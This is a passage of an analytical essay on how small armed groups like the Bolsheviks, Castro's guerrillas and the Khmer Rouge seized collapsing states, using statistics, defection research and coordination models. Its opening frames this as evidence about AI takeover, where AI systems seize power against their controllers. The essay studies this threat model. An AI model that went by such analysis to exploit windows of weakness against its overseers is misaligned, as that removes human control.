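# Small armed groups that seized power as states collapsed, and what they suggest about AI

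## The claim that violent minorities rarely win

Small armed organisations have occasionally taken control of entire states. The best-known twentieth-century cases include the Bolsheviks in Russia in 1917, Fidel Castro's guerrillas in Cuba in 1959 and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1975. Each started as an armed vanguard, a small, disciplined organisation that aims to take state power on behalf of a larger group it claims to lead, such as the workers or the peasants. Most armed vanguards fail, and scholars disagree about why a few succeeded. Some hold that the state had already collapsed before the vanguard acted, while others think that a determined minority can create the opportunity it needs. The answer matters for AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against the wishes of the people meant to control them, because such systems might also start out far weaker than the governments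 around them.

A state has collapsed when its government can no longer get people, above all its own soldiers and police, to obey its orders. A window is a limited period when a state is weak enough that a force that would normally lose can take it. A window can open well before the state collapses, and a state can collapse when nobody is ready to take advantage of it.

### Three governments that fell

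In October 1917, by the old Russian calendar, the Bolsheviks, a Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, overthrew the Provisional Government that had replaced the tsar about eight months earlier. They took Petrograd, the capital, within about two days, but 1914-1918-online's *Russian Civil War* describes longer street fighting in Moscow. A civil war followed the takeover.

Castro's movement fought the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista from 1956 until Batista fled the country at the start of 1959. Batista had come to power in a coup, and according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Study of Internal Conflict (SOIC)* (2023), the regime's failure to win legitimacy made the insurgents' victory possible.

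The Khmer Rouge, the armed movement of Cambodia's communist party, rebelled in the late 1960s and captured the capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975. By then the war in Vietnam had spread into Cambodia, and both sides there relied on foreign backers.

### What the 26 percent counts

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) supplied the main statistical evidence that violent minorities rarely win. It examined 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded, compared with 53 percent of the nonviolent ones. Terrorist groups did even worse, achieving their policy objectives 7 percent of the time in a count by Max Abrahms that the article cites. The strongest version of the claim is that a group that takes up arms against a state will usually fail, and that it could have roughly doubled its chances by staying nonviolent.

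According to Nicholasen's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Erica Chenoweth had studied terrorism, civil war and the great revolutions, including the Russian one, and suspected that only force had ever brought about major political change. Chenoweth was challenged at a 2006 workshop to prove it, and spent two years collecting data with Maria Stephan. The data suggested that the suspicion was wrong.

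In their data, a campaign is a sustained, organised series of actions against a government or occupier with a stated goal, nearly always to bring down the government, drive out the occupier or secede. It may last days or years, and unlike a riot it has recognisable leaders and often a name. A campaign counts as a success if its stated goal comes about within two years of its end and it had a discernible effect on the result. Major concessions short of the goal count as a "limited success". Anything less counts as a failure, as does any campaign still running in 2006, such as the West Papuan one against Indonesia, which began in 1964.

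Counting unfinished wars as failures lowers the 26 percent figure, and so does pooling campaigns with different goals. "The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns," the opening chapter of *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011), the book that expanded the article of the same title, reports that four of forty-one violent secession campaigns succeeded. An armed vanguard wants the whole state, so secession campaigns are the wrong comparison. If about 215 of the 323 campaigns were violent, dropping the secessionists lifts the success rate of the rest to roughly 30 percent. The choice of sources raises the figure, because the violent cases come largely from lists of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which leave out groups that the police broke up in their first months. The data also exclude military coups, because the study was meant to cover challengers from outside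 the state.

The two publications also disagree on the trend. In the article's regressions, violent campaigns did better during and after the Cold War than before it. According to the book's opening chapter, the success rates of violent insurgencies have declined.

### Why force should be a handicap

Stephan and Chenoweth attribute the greater success of nonviolent campaigns to participation and legitimacy. More people will join a strike or a boycott than will pick up a rifle, and a larger movement can put pressure on a regime from more sides. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, confirmed that nonviolent movements since 1945 have drawn more people than violent ones. A government can easily justify shooting at armed rebels, but shooting at unarmed opponents tends to turn the public and foreign governments against it.

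The last part of the argument is about defection, which means that soldiers or officials refuse to serve the government, whether they change sides, desert or stand aside. Soldiers who go over to guerrillas face the same risk from their own officers as those who go over to an unarmed crowd, but the guerrillas may also kill them. An armed campaign should therefore make an army more united.

The paper's tests support this only in part. Nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether the security forces defected. Nonviolent campaigns were forty-six times more likely to succeed when defections occurred (a figure that rests on 94 cases), but for violent campaigns the effect of defections was too weak to distinguish from chance. Open support from a foreign state nearly tripled a violent campaign's chances of success but did not improve a nonviolent one's.

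Only about 32 percent of the successful violent campaigns saw large defections, which at face value counts against the view that rebels win when armies dissolve. But the measure is crude. It records only whether there were large, systematic breakdowns in carrying out orders, and it leaves out civil servants. It also ignores timing, and much of the dispute about vanguards depends on whether the army collapsed before the rebels' final advance or because of it.

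The comparison between the two methods is disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reran the book's analysis and found that some results had been misreported in favour of civil resistance and that others did not hold under modest changes to the statistical model. They saw no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. The low success rate of armed campaigns does not depend on this comparison because it is a simple count, though it is only as reliable as the coding behind it.

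### How Russia, Cuba and Cambodia fit the data

*Why the Russian Revolution actually owes its success to nonviolent resistance* (Waging Nonviolence, 2021) notes that Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book often uses Russia as an example of a violent insurgency that won, and that a later book by Chenoweth codes it the same way. The article disputes that label. Strikes and mutinies brought down the tsar in February, and soldiers ignored orders again in June, August and October. The takeover of Petrograd killed a handful of people, and the mass killing came later, in the civil war.

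If that is right, Russia belongs in the other category and the record of armed revolt is slightly worse than it looks. But reclassifying Russia matters less to the question about vanguards than it seems to. The Bolsheviks commanded armed men who helped to occupy the capital, and two months later the Bolsheviks dissolved an elected assembly by force. A small armed organisation ended up in control of the state, and it hardly needed to shoot to get there because the state was already collapsing.

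On a plain reading, Cuba and Cambodia both meet the published criteria for violent success. In each, an armed movement from outside the state set out to remove a government, fought a war and held the capital at the end. Cambodia fits less well because the Khmer Rouge owed much of its rise to Vietnamese troops. Chenoweth and Stephan do not count the Greek resistance of the Second World War as a full success, because the Allies' victory forced the Germans out, and a sceptic could object to Cambodia on similar grounds.

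*The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* reports that more than one in four violent campaigns succeeded, and that those successes tended to come with outside support or mass popular backing. A foreign sponsor and a weak or predatory regime can together make an insurgency look capable of winning, which attracts recruits. But sponsors are fickle, and their money can undermine a movement's discipline. The two best-known advocates of the claim therefore already accept that a weak state helps produce the exceptions.

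Their definition of success stops at victory or shortly after, and armed victors seem better at staying in power than unarmed ones. *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* estimates a counterrevolution's chance of success at about 50 percent after a nonviolent revolution and 10 percent after a very violent one. Its evidence includes a comparison of Cuba's revolutions of 1933 and 1959.

### What a counterexample can show

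The three cases are consistent with the claim that violent minorities rarely win, since a 26 percent success rate includes some victories. They refute only the stronger claim that such groups never win, which no one cited here makes. If the cases are in the data, they are already counted in the 26 percent, and describing them at length does not raise that figure.

An average success rate can conceal how much a campaign's chances depend on the condition of the state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one armed campaign in ten meets a collapsing state and 80 percent of those succeed, while the other nine in ten meet a functioning state and 20 percent of those succeed. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26 percent. The overall rate would also be 26 percent if every campaign had that same chance regardless of the state's condition. Someone planning for the first case should worry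 much more about periods of state weakness than someone planning for the second, but the published average is the same in both. Distinguishing them requires a separate base rate for weak states, which is the share of all comparable attempts against weak states that succeeded, including forgotten ones.

Averages can also mislead because groups do not choose violence at random. A comment on the LessWrong post *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule* gives a hypothetical example in which causes' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, groups with a chance below 0.1 turn to violence, and violence triples that chance. Nonviolent campaigns then succeed 55 percent of the time and violent ones 15 percent, although violence helped every group that used it. A reply points out that Chenoweth and Stephan tried to deal with this problem in their book. Crabtree and Holbein dispute how well this worked,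 since they judge the results sensitive to factors left out of the models.

Collecting more winners does not solve any of this. The sociologist Jeff Goodwin, in *No Other Way Out*, lists eighteen major social revolutions between 1789 and 1989, including those in Russia, Cuba and Cambodia. Explaining the victors' success by what they had in common would be what statisticians call selection on the outcome, the error of inferring the causes of success from successes alone. The most obvious mistake would be to credit their small beginnings. William R. Polk, in *Violent Politics* (2007), observes that insurgencies in general begin with almost absurdly tiny groups; in Cyprus, fewer than eighty men took on the British colonial government. If nearly all insurgencies start small, a small start cannot explain which ones win.

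### Small by what measure

"Small" can also refer to several groups, and people arguing about vanguards often switch between them. The narrowest is the armed core, the people who carry weapons and take orders. The party members around it may never fire a shot, but they organise, print, recruit and vote as told. Active supporters are a wider group who strike, hide fugitives, give money or march.

A mass of active supporters can still be a small share of a country's population. Chenoweth told Nicholasen that active participation by 3.5 percent of the population guaranteed a nonviolent campaign's success. In the United States that would be about 11.5 million people, a minority but far larger than a vanguard.

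Other people may dislike the rebels but stand aside rather than fight for the government. When they include the garrison of the capital, their inaction can help the rebels more than an extra division would. Finally, a group may have allied or foreign troops fighting beside it or in its place, so a party with only a few thousand members can be militarily strong if it has a neighbour's army at its side.

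Whether the Bolsheviks count as a minority depends on where they are counted. In the autumn of 1917 they were a minority in Russia as a whole, and they won only about a quarter of the seats in the elections to the Constituent Assembly. But in Petrograd, the city that mattered most for taking power, they had controlled a working majority of the Soviet, the council of workers' and soldiers' delegates, since September, according to Waging Nonviolence.

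### Five features for comparing cases

Winning and losing groups can be compared on five features. Each needs evidence from before the outcome. Otherwise "the state was weak" just means "the state fell", and every victory confirms the theory.

- War: whether the state was fighting, or had just lost, a war other than the one against the vanguard. The insurgency itself does not count, or every case would qualify.
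- Elite split: an open break among the people who run a state, its army or its economy, so that some stop defending the government. Private grumbling is not enough. The Russian generals who told the tsar in 1917 to abdicate are a clear example.
- State of the army: whether soldiers and police still carried out orders to fight, and if they stopped, whether they did so before the vanguard's main attack or under its pressure.
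- Patron: a foreign state that supplies a rebel group with arms, money, refuge or troops. Stephan and Chenoweth could count only open aid, since covert aid seldom leaves a public record, so case histories may turn up patrons that their figures miss.
- Size at the start and at victory: two numbers, each with a note of who is in it. A group that began with eighty fighters and won with fifty thousand is evidence about growth, and only the second number describes the force that took the state.

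## The view that the state falls first

Structural explanations of revolution trace a government's fall to its debts, its wars, its quarrels with the rich and its weak hold over its soldiers. On this view, the rebels' skill may determine who takes over, but it seldom determines whether the government falls. This implies that the army stops obeying before the rebels make their decisive move.

The best-known version of this view is in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), in which the sociologist Theda Skocpol compared the revolutions in France, Russia and China. Skocpol argued that no revolution can succeed until the state breaks down. According to Tófalvi's summary in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change* (2013), the sign of breakdown is that the central administration has lost control of its army and police.

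According to Goodwin's *No Other Way Out* (2001), Skocpol found that revolutionaries had not caused the crisis in any of the three countries. Competition with foreign states was a major cause. Rulers who needed money tried to take more from landed elites, the elites resisted, and the struggle paralysed the government. Those elites had relied on the government to keep order in the countryside, so they were now exposed to revolt from below. Peasants and revolutionaries then took advantage of the crisis, sometimes years later. In China, the communists won in 1949, almost four decades after the last emperor fell. That gap leaves room for other causes, including Japan's invasion and the army that the communists built.

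Goodwin builds on Skocpol but first asks why people join revolutionary movements. The title of *No Other Way Out* comes from the Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky, who wrote that a revolution happens only when people have no other way out. Voting, petitioning and demonstrating are less dangerous than fighting, so most people with a grievance try those first. A government that excludes its opponents and shoots at them indiscriminately takes away these safer options. It also gives people with no interest in revolutionary ideas a reason to seek armed protection. Overwhelming repression can still crush a movement, so the governments most likely to produce strong insurgencies are violent but weak, with little control over their mountains and border provinces.

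Many strong insurgencies lose. Goodwin argues that the governments most vulnerable to overthrow are also patrimonial, meaning officials owe their posts to loyalty or kinship rather than training. Such a government struggles to drop an unpopular leader, share power or run a war efficiently, and a dictator who monopolises power may drive even the wealthy into opposition. The government may then fall to a movement that is neither the largest nor the best organised of its kind.

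Goodwin uses this argument to explain why the Sandinista guerrillas took Nicaragua in 1979 while comparable movements in El Salvador and Guatemala fought for years without winning. The Somoza dictatorship in Nicaragua was less coherent than the military regimes in those two countries and had less control over its territory. Goodwin also examines Honduras, which was as poor as its neighbours but produced no strong revolutionary movement. By including these three countries, Goodwin avoids studying only successful revolutions. But with only four countries in the comparison, many other differences between them could explain the results.

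### Armies that stay loyal

Katherine Chorley's *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943) and Russell's *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force* (1974), a systematic comparison, both focus on the army. According to Barany's *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* (2013), both concluded that a revolution will fail if the army remains intact and the government uses it effectively. Even Lenin, the leading advocate of the vanguard party, thought that no mass revolution could win without help from part of the old regime's forces. Barany makes a slightly weaker claim, that the army's neutrality can be enough for a revolution to succeed.

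Russell began by asking why South Africa, despite its oppression, had seen no rebellion like Cuba's. The main study compared seven mass rebellions that succeeded with seven that failed. The successes were Mexico (1911), Albania (1924), Afghanistan (1929), Brazil (1930), China (1949), Bolivia (1952) and Cuba (1959). The failures were Cuba (1912), Italy (1914), Honduras (1933), Austria (1934), Spain (1934), Colombia (1948) and Burma (1953). Russell examined how the armed forces behaved in each case. According to Tófalvi, Russell found that rebellions failed when the army and police stayed united and the government used them effectively.

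Russell chose equal numbers of successful and failed rebellions, which helps to show what separates them. The sample cannot show how often rebellions succeed, because this choice fixed the success rate at one half. Russell also included only mass rebellions, which leaves out small bands that the police broke up early. And a link between disloyal soldiers and victorious rebels does not show whether the disloyalty came before the rebels' success or after it.

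Russell's result seems to conflict with Stephan and Chenoweth's finding that only about a third of successful violent campaigns saw large defections. But Russell's condition covers more than defection, since an army may stay loyal and still be too divided, or used too badly, to defend the government.

### From an empty treasury to a disobedient army

Russell did not ask why some armies stay loyal. The structural explanation starts with money, which a government runs short of in a long war or a debt crisis. A government that loses a war also loses soldiers and prestige. Tófalvi cites the political scientist Eva Bellin, who lists a state's inability to fund its forces among the main reasons it loses control of them. Bellin also found that Middle Eastern governments maintained or raised their defence budgets while their economies struggled. A government in financial trouble can therefore protect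 itself for a while by paying its soldiers first.

If the state pays its soldiers first, officials may lose their salaries, or landowners and businesses may face new taxes, and some of them decide they would do better under another government. This split among elites can spread directly to the army, because some officers come from the same families. It also confuses the chain of command, because when ministers and generals quarrel in public, a captain has to guess whose orders will still count next month.

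By this point the soldiers may be unpaid or defeated. The economists Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe, whose work Tófalvi applies to armies, distinguish between vertical loyalty, which ties subordinates to their superiors, and horizontal loyalty, which ties them to one another. Pay, promotion and fear of punishment support vertical loyalty. As these weaken, soldiers care more about what their comrades, families and ethnic groups think of the government.

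Conscripts have the weakest vertical ties, since they serve briefly and rarely expect a military career. Barany lists seven uprisings between 2000 and 2011 that succeeded in countries with conscript armies and four that failed against professional ones. Syria does not fit this pattern, because its army relied heavily on conscripts and most of it still stood by the government in 2011.

Rulers who distrust their army often set up rival forces to guard against it, and this can backfire. In *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, Dworschak reports that recent research has found that splitting the security forces into parallel units makes defection more likely, because it makes them harder to oversee and breeds resentment. Dworschak argues that the effect depends heavily on why the government split them.

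Tófalvi calls the mildest form of disloyalty noncompliance, as when an officer fails to pass on an order or a unit stays in its barracks. Tófalvi uses "defection" narrowly, for desertion or active sabotage of orders, and "sedition" for an attempt to bring the government down. Noncompliance may be all that a vanguard needs, because a force far smaller than the garrison can win if the garrison will not fight.

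Each unit's refusal then makes the next more likely, because officers can punish a lone mutineer but not half the army. As refusals multiply, staying loyal becomes more dangerous than refusing, because loyal units have to do more of the fighting and the winners may later hold them to account. This step needs more evidence, and Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025) point out in *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* that mutinies have received little empirical attention.

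### When refusal exceeds strength

Economists model this tipping point as a global game of regime change, in which many people decide at the same time whether to turn against a government without knowing exactly how strong it is. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), A is the share of people who turn against the government and θ (theta) is the government's strength. The government falls if A ≥ θ. If θ is zero or less, it falls even if nobody acts, and if θ is greater than 1, it survives even if everybody does. Between those limits, the outcome depends on how many people act.

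The people in the model can be ordinary citizens, officers or members of the elite. In the case of a wavering army, they are the soldiers and officials on whom the government depends, and A is the share who refuse to defend it. Suppose a small party persuades 12 percent of them to refuse. A government with a strength of 0.10 falls, because 0.12 is greater than 0.10. A government with a strength of 0.70 survives, and the party would need almost six times as many refusals to bring it down. The party has the same leaders and the same plan in both countries, but someone who studied only the first might give the leaders all the credit for the government's fall.

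Real rebellions are also alike in how few people take part. Kamrava's *A Concise History of Revolution* cites the political scientist Mark Lichbach, whose "five percent rule" holds that active rebels are a small minority in every kind of revolt, from student protests to the Russian and Cuban revolutions. If the share of active rebels varies so little, it cannot explain much about why some rebellions succeed and others fail. The rule does not cover how many soldiers refuse orders, which may vary far more.

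Holding refusal at 12 percent is a simplification, because people are more willing to refuse when they think the government is weak. In the full model, each person receives a private, slightly inaccurate impression of θ. Those who join a successful overthrow gain b, those who join a failed one lose k, and those who stay out get nothing. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above k/(b + k), so everyone joins if their impression of θ is below the same cut-off.

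Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose the benefit equals the cost, people start out expecting a strength of about 0.5 (with a standard deviation of 1), and their private impressions have a standard error of 0.2. The cut-off is then 0.5. About 98 percent of people refuse under the government with a strength of 0.10, compared with about 16 percent under the one with a strength of 0.70. If strength falls from 0.6 to 0.4, refusal rises from 31 percent to 69 percent, and a government that would have survived is defeated. A government can therefore decay for years with little visible effect and then lose most of its defenders at once.

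Leaders can still have some effect in the model. When people's impressions become almost exact, the government falls if θ is no greater than b/(b + k). That threshold is 0.5 when benefit and cost are equal, and 0.75 when the benefit is three times the cost. At 0.75, even the government with a strength of 0.70 falls. Leaders who can promise their supporters more, or protect them from punishment, might defeat a state that would otherwise have survived. The model includes what people expect of one another, but because everyone decides at once, it leaves out the days or weeks in which one regiment watches what another does.

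### What the record of coups adds

Baker and colleagues fitted the model to data on coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. Coup attempts occurred in 839 country-years and succeeded in 376 of them, or 45 percent. Violent campaigns succeeded much less often, at 26 percent, perhaps because people who launch coups often already command part of the army. For the same reason, coups are an imperfect guide to how an armed vanguard would fare, since a vanguard usually starts outside the state.

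Simple averages seem to support the structural view. The economy shrank by an average of 2.1 percent in country-years with a successful coup, but grew by 0.2 percent in those with a failed coup and by 1.9 percent in those with neither. The regimes that fell to coups also tended to be younger. But a coup may itself damage the economy, and a change of regime restarts the count of the regime's age. When Baker and colleagues used conditions from the previous year in the model, they found no clear effect of growth or regime age on the government's strength. Both affected how attractive a coup was, and so how often people attempted one. The estimates of strength are less precise than those of attractiveness, because only the country-years with coup attempts contain information about strength.

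Baker and colleagues also simulated a world of weaker regimes. The number of country-years with successful coups rose by roughly 15 percent, from 173 to about 200. The number with attempts stayed at 398 because they assumed that whether anyone attempts a coup depends only on the expected benefits. Real plotters presumably also look for signs of weakness.

They weakened regimes in this simulation by increasing coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to protect themselves against their own officers. In the data, regimes with more coup-proofing tended to be weaker. Baker and colleagues suggest that rulers adopt it because they are already in danger. Another possibility, based on research on parallel security forces, is that coup-proofing itself makes soldiers less loyal.

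The study does not establish how small groups fare. Baker and colleagues classed 198 coup attempts as weak, and all of them failed. But they classed an attempt as weak if the dataset labelled it conspiratorial, and that label is a poor measure of how many people took part.

### Weakened states that nobody seized

The main objection to the structural view is that many governments lose wars, run out of money or face mutinies and still stay in power. *The Study of Revolution*, a University of Colorado textbook, raises this problem about the Arab uprisings of 2011, which students explain by conditions that had existed for decades. Those conditions don't explain why people revolted when they did. Goodwin similarly notes in *No Other Way Out* that colonial rule is often listed among the conditions for revolution, yet revolutionaries overthrew relatively few colonial regimes.

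Russia in 1905 is a difficult case for the theory. The government had lost a war to Japan, its soldiers were mutinying, and the Bolsheviks were already an organised faction. According to *Mutiny amid Repression*, a history of Russian soldiers in the revolution of 1905–1906, seven soviets appeared in October, fourteen in November and fourteen more in December. Yet the tsar kept his throne for another eleven years.

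Structuralists can reply that a weakened state has not necessarily collapsed. Kamrava notes that the security services often keep working after much of the civilian government has stopped. In 1905 enough of the Russian army still obeyed to put down the revolution, so the case fits the claim that governments survive as long as their armies obey. This reply works only if researchers can judge an army's obedience before they know the outcome. Goodwin concedes in *No Other Way Out* that the definition of revolution already implies the importance of breakdown. The claim that no revolution succeeds without a breakdown is therefore partly true by definition. Evidence can instead test claims about what causes the breakdown and when it begins.

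Structuralists also treat collapse as necessary but not sufficient for a revolution. Goodwin argues that if no revolutionary movement is ready, surviving factions of the old regime or more moderate groups will rebuild the state. Kamrava similarly argues that revolutions are rare because they require three uncommon conditions at the same time: weak institutions, organised challengers and a public willing to follow them. These requirements explain why crises greatly outnumber seizures of power. They also limit what the theory can predict, since a list of weak states shows where a vanguard might win but not how often vanguards do.

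Even scholars who put the state at the centre disagree about the order of events. Kamrava distinguishes spontaneous revolutions, in which the state starts to break down first, from planned ones, in which an organised group appears first and sets out to defeat the government's forces. Kamrava gives Cuba as an example of a planned revolution and Che Guevara's campaign in Bolivia as a failed attempt at one. Both kinds require that the army be defeated or defect, but in a planned revolution the challengers may bring this about themselves.

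Goodwin accepts in *No Other Way Out* that insurgents often help weaken the state. An insurgency can worsen a dictator's quarrels with the wealthy and with foreign backers, and it can damage the economy until the government runs short of money. The vanguard may therefore have partly caused the fiscal crisis and elite split that structuralists cite to explain its victory.

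## The view that a determined minority can make its own opening

Revolutionary leaders have usually claimed a larger role for themselves than they have in structural theories. Lenin, Trotsky and Che Guevara all argued that a revolution needs an organisation that prepares before a crisis and acts during it. Lenin and Trotsky thought this organisation had to wait for the crisis, while Guevara thought it could create much of the crisis by fighting.

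### Lenin's professional revolutionaries

Lenin made the case for a vanguard party in *What Is To Be Done?* (1902), fifteen years before he took power, so hindsight did not shape it. He began with the failure of earlier Marxist groups. Between 1894 and 1901, Russian students formed Marxist study circles, got to know some workers and soon moved on to leaflets and demonstrations. The police, who usually knew the leaders already, let each circle grow until they had evidence, then arrested most of its members and left a few free "for breeding". Lenin quotes another socialist's estimate that a young agitator lasted four to six months. Strikes were spreading, but the arrests kept removing the people who might have led them.

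Lenin drew five conclusions:

1. No revolutionary movement lasts without a stable group of leaders.
2. The more people join a movement spontaneously, the more it needs such a group.
3. The group should consist mainly of people who work at revolution full time.
4. Under an autocracy, the police find it harder to destroy a group that admits only trained professionals.
5. A secure core allows more people outside it to take part.

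Lenin therefore wanted a small party inside a large movement. The socialist journal *Svoboda* objected that the police could easily arrest "a dozen wise men", but that nobody could wreck a movement rooted in the masses. Lenin replied that this confused the movement with its organisation. Although the police could not end the workers' discontent, they had repeatedly arrested the people who gave it continuity.

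Lenin also considered the objection that a powerful secret party might attack too early. He admitted that it could, but thought scattered groups were more likely to, since some had already turned to terrorism to stir up a sluggish movement.

Most of the book's argument is about how a party could survive the police, and it assumes that a mass movement was already growing. Its most famous line, "Give us an organisation of revolutionaries, and we will overturn Russia", overstates this argument by making it sound as if organisation were enough.

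### When Lenin thought a rising could succeed

Lenin's opponents accused him of Blanquism, after Auguste Blanqui, a French revolutionary who believed a well-organised conspiracy could seize power by itself. Lenin answered in *Marxism and Insurrection*, a September 1917 letter to his party's leaders, by setting three conditions for a rising. It must rely on a whole class rather than on a party or a conspiracy. There must be a revolutionary upsurge among the people. And it must come when the movement's most active supporters are at their most energetic and its enemies and half-hearted friends are wavering most.

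He applied these conditions to his own party. In July 1917, armed demonstrators had at times controlled Petrograd, and some Bolsheviks thought the party should have taken power. Lenin disagreed. He argued that the party had not yet won a majority among the workers and soldiers of Petrograd and Moscow, that the rest of the country was quieter, that the party's opponents were still united and, above all, that the army and the provinces would have marched on the capital. By September, after General Lavr Kornilov's failed revolt against the government, he believed all this had changed.

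Lenin was comparing the same party, under the same leaders, at two points ten weeks apart, and he explained the difference mainly by changes outside the party. A structuralist could accept most of his account. But one of those changes was that the Bolsheviks had won over the soviets, partly through their own efforts.

The weak point in Lenin's theory is who decides whether the conditions exist. In the spring of 1917, according to Trotsky, Lenin said that the Bolsheviks were a minority and knew how to wait. On 12 September, he wrote in *The Bolsheviks Must Assume Power* (Lenin, 1917) that the party had an "active majority" of the revolutionaries in the two main cities. Within two days he claimed that it had a majority of the whole people, and his chief evidence was the resignation of one minister. The Bolsheviks did not win a majority in the Constituent Assembly elections soon afterwards.

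Trotsky, in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, defended the claim of majority support by redefining it. He argued that a referendum on the rising would have given a confused result because people in different places reach the same conclusion at different times. In Tambov province, home to more than three million people, the local soviet had no Bolshevik group until shortly before October. Trotsky thought the party would win over such places by acting. That may be true of some revolutions, but it means nobody can check whether the party has a majority until it has taken power.

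### The parties that did not take power

Trotsky, who helped lead the October rising, made the best argument that organisation matters. In February 1917, crowds and mutinous soldiers overthrew the tsar without a party to direct them, and power passed to politicians who had tried to restrain them. He saw much the same pattern in Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1918. He argued that the propertied classes can take over a fallen state because they already have education, newspapers and institutions. Workers have only their numbers and organisation, so without a party they can bring down a government and see others take power.

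By Trotsky's estimate, they also have only weeks to act, or at most a few months. The middle classes may support a radical party during a crisis, but if it hesitates they lose confidence and look elsewhere for rescue. Leaders therefore have to recognise the opportunity while it lasts, and revolutionaries are bad at this. Trotsky repeats the writer Alexander Herzen's complaint that the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin always thought revolution was imminent when the conditions for it had only begun to develop.

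On this view, the weakness of the state cannot explain why the Bolsheviks won and others did not, because every Russian party faced the same weak government in 1917. The Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' Marxist rivals, and the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had a large peasant following, had led the soviets for months. Kornilov had commanded the army. Yet only the Bolsheviks took the state and kept it. Trotsky extended the argument to the Paris Commune of 1871 and to failed revolutions in Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bavaria, Italy, China and Spain. In his view, the party had been the weakest element each time, which would mean that weak states are fairly common but capable vanguards are rare.

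The Russian part of this argument is stronger than the international part, but it also has a flaw. The Mensheviks did not try to take power, because they believed that Russia was too undeveloped for socialism and that seizing power for the workers would be wrong. The Bolsheviks may therefore have differed from them more in what they wanted than in how well they were organised.

Governments abroad were not equally weak. Trotsky himself notes that Germany's Social Democrats could still use soldiers against the workers. Hungary's communists took power in March 1919 but lost it within about four months as the Romanian army advanced. Finland's Reds, whom Trotsky does not list, seized Helsinki in January 1918, and German troops captured it in April. A better party might not have saved either group. Blaming these defeats on weak parties also risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to call a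 party weak once it has lost.

Levitsky and Way's *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* raises a different doubt, about how organized these minorities were when they took power. It describes the Bolshevik Party as initially weak and divided, and notes that Cuba's Communist Party did not exist until six years after the revolution. In Levitsky and Way's account, revolutionary regimes got their discipline largely from the wars they fought after taking power. Someone looking back from the Soviet Union of the 1930s could easily credit the party of 1917 with a cohesion it did not have. But Castro had an armed movement long before he had a ruling party, so the Cuban example counts only against the need for a formal party.

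The counterfactual argument is also narrower than it seems. A vanguard's chance of taking power is the chance that the government falls, multiplied by the chance that the vanguard takes over if the government falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government has a 30 percent chance of falling. A disorganised group with a 10 percent chance of taking over after the fall has a 3 percent chance of power overall. A disciplined group with a 60 percent chance of taking over has an 18 percent chance overall. Discipline makes success six times as likely without making the government any more likely to fall. Trotsky's argument is mostly about the chance of taking over after the government falls, while Guevara made a bolder claim about the chance that it falls.

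### Guevara and the foco

In *Guerrilla Warfare* (1960), Guevara, an Argentine doctor who had fought in Castro's war, drew three lessons from the victory: popular forces can defeat an army, revolutionaries need not wait until all the conditions for revolution exist because the insurrection can create them, and in Latin America they should fight mainly in the countryside. The second lesson broke with Lenin, who had told his party that a rising in July 1917 would have been a mistake because the conditions did not yet exist. Guevara dismissed revolutionaries who waited for such conditions to arrive "in some mechanical way".

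The theory became known as *foco*, Spanish for "focus" or "centre", after the small guerrilla band it begins with. In the theory, the band first survives in a remote area, which shows that people can defy the army. Local peasants who already want land begin to help and then to join. The government responds with open force and loses whatever legal respectability it had, so more people turn against it. Eventually the band grows into a regular army, and this larger force defeats the government. Guevara considered that growth essential because guerrilla warfare cannot win a complete victory by itself.

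Guevara also set limits that his admirers often ignored. He wrote that a foco could not establish itself without a "necessary minimum", and that people had to see that peaceful argument was futile. He observed that bandits might have courage, discipline and local knowledge, but the authorities destroyed them because they lacked popular support. He also ruled out guerrilla war against any government that had come to power through some kind of popular vote, "fraudulent or not", and kept up an appearance of legality. By that test, Bolivia was a poor choice for the campaign in which he died in 1967. ARSOF History's *Che Guevara* reports that Bolivia's president had won more than 60 percent of the vote.

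By 1963 the theory had changed. In *Guerrilla Warfare: A Method*, Guevara (1963) wrote that it was "not always necessary" to wait, a slightly more cautious claim than before, and warned that guerrillas without popular support were heading for disaster. But he now thought that objective conditions favoured armed struggle everywhere in Latin America. He also wanted revolutionaries to force governments to drop their legal façade, which he had once treated as a reason to hold back. Childs, in *An Historical Critique of the Emergence and Evolution of Ernesto Che Guevara's Foco Theory* (2009), traces many such revisions between 1960 and 1967 and relates them to Cuban politics. The theory was therefore partly an instrument of Cuban policy, so it is risky to read any one version as a neutral account of how Castro won.

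The French writer Régis Debray took the idea furthest in *Revolution in the Revolution?* (1967). Lenin had wanted a party to lead the armed struggle, but Debray argued that the guerrilla force was itself "the party in embryo". New Left Review's *The Marxism of Regis Debray* says the book mixes absolute moral duty with intensely practical concerns, down to sugar, salt and boots.

The American Marxist Martin Glaberman was less impressed. In *Regis Debray* (1968), he compared the book with an essay that Debray had published in 1965. In the essay, Debray had warned that a foco would fail as a complete strategy, and had wanted political leaders to control the fighting. In the book, two years later, he treated the cities as a source of corruption and wanted an armed force independent of the civilian population. Glaberman thought this amounted to a putsch. Debray had also written in 1965 that the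 foco was at best secondary in Bolivia, where armed miners were leading the struggle. After the army defeated the miners, he dropped that judgement and blamed their Trotskyist allies.

### How a small band could change the outcome

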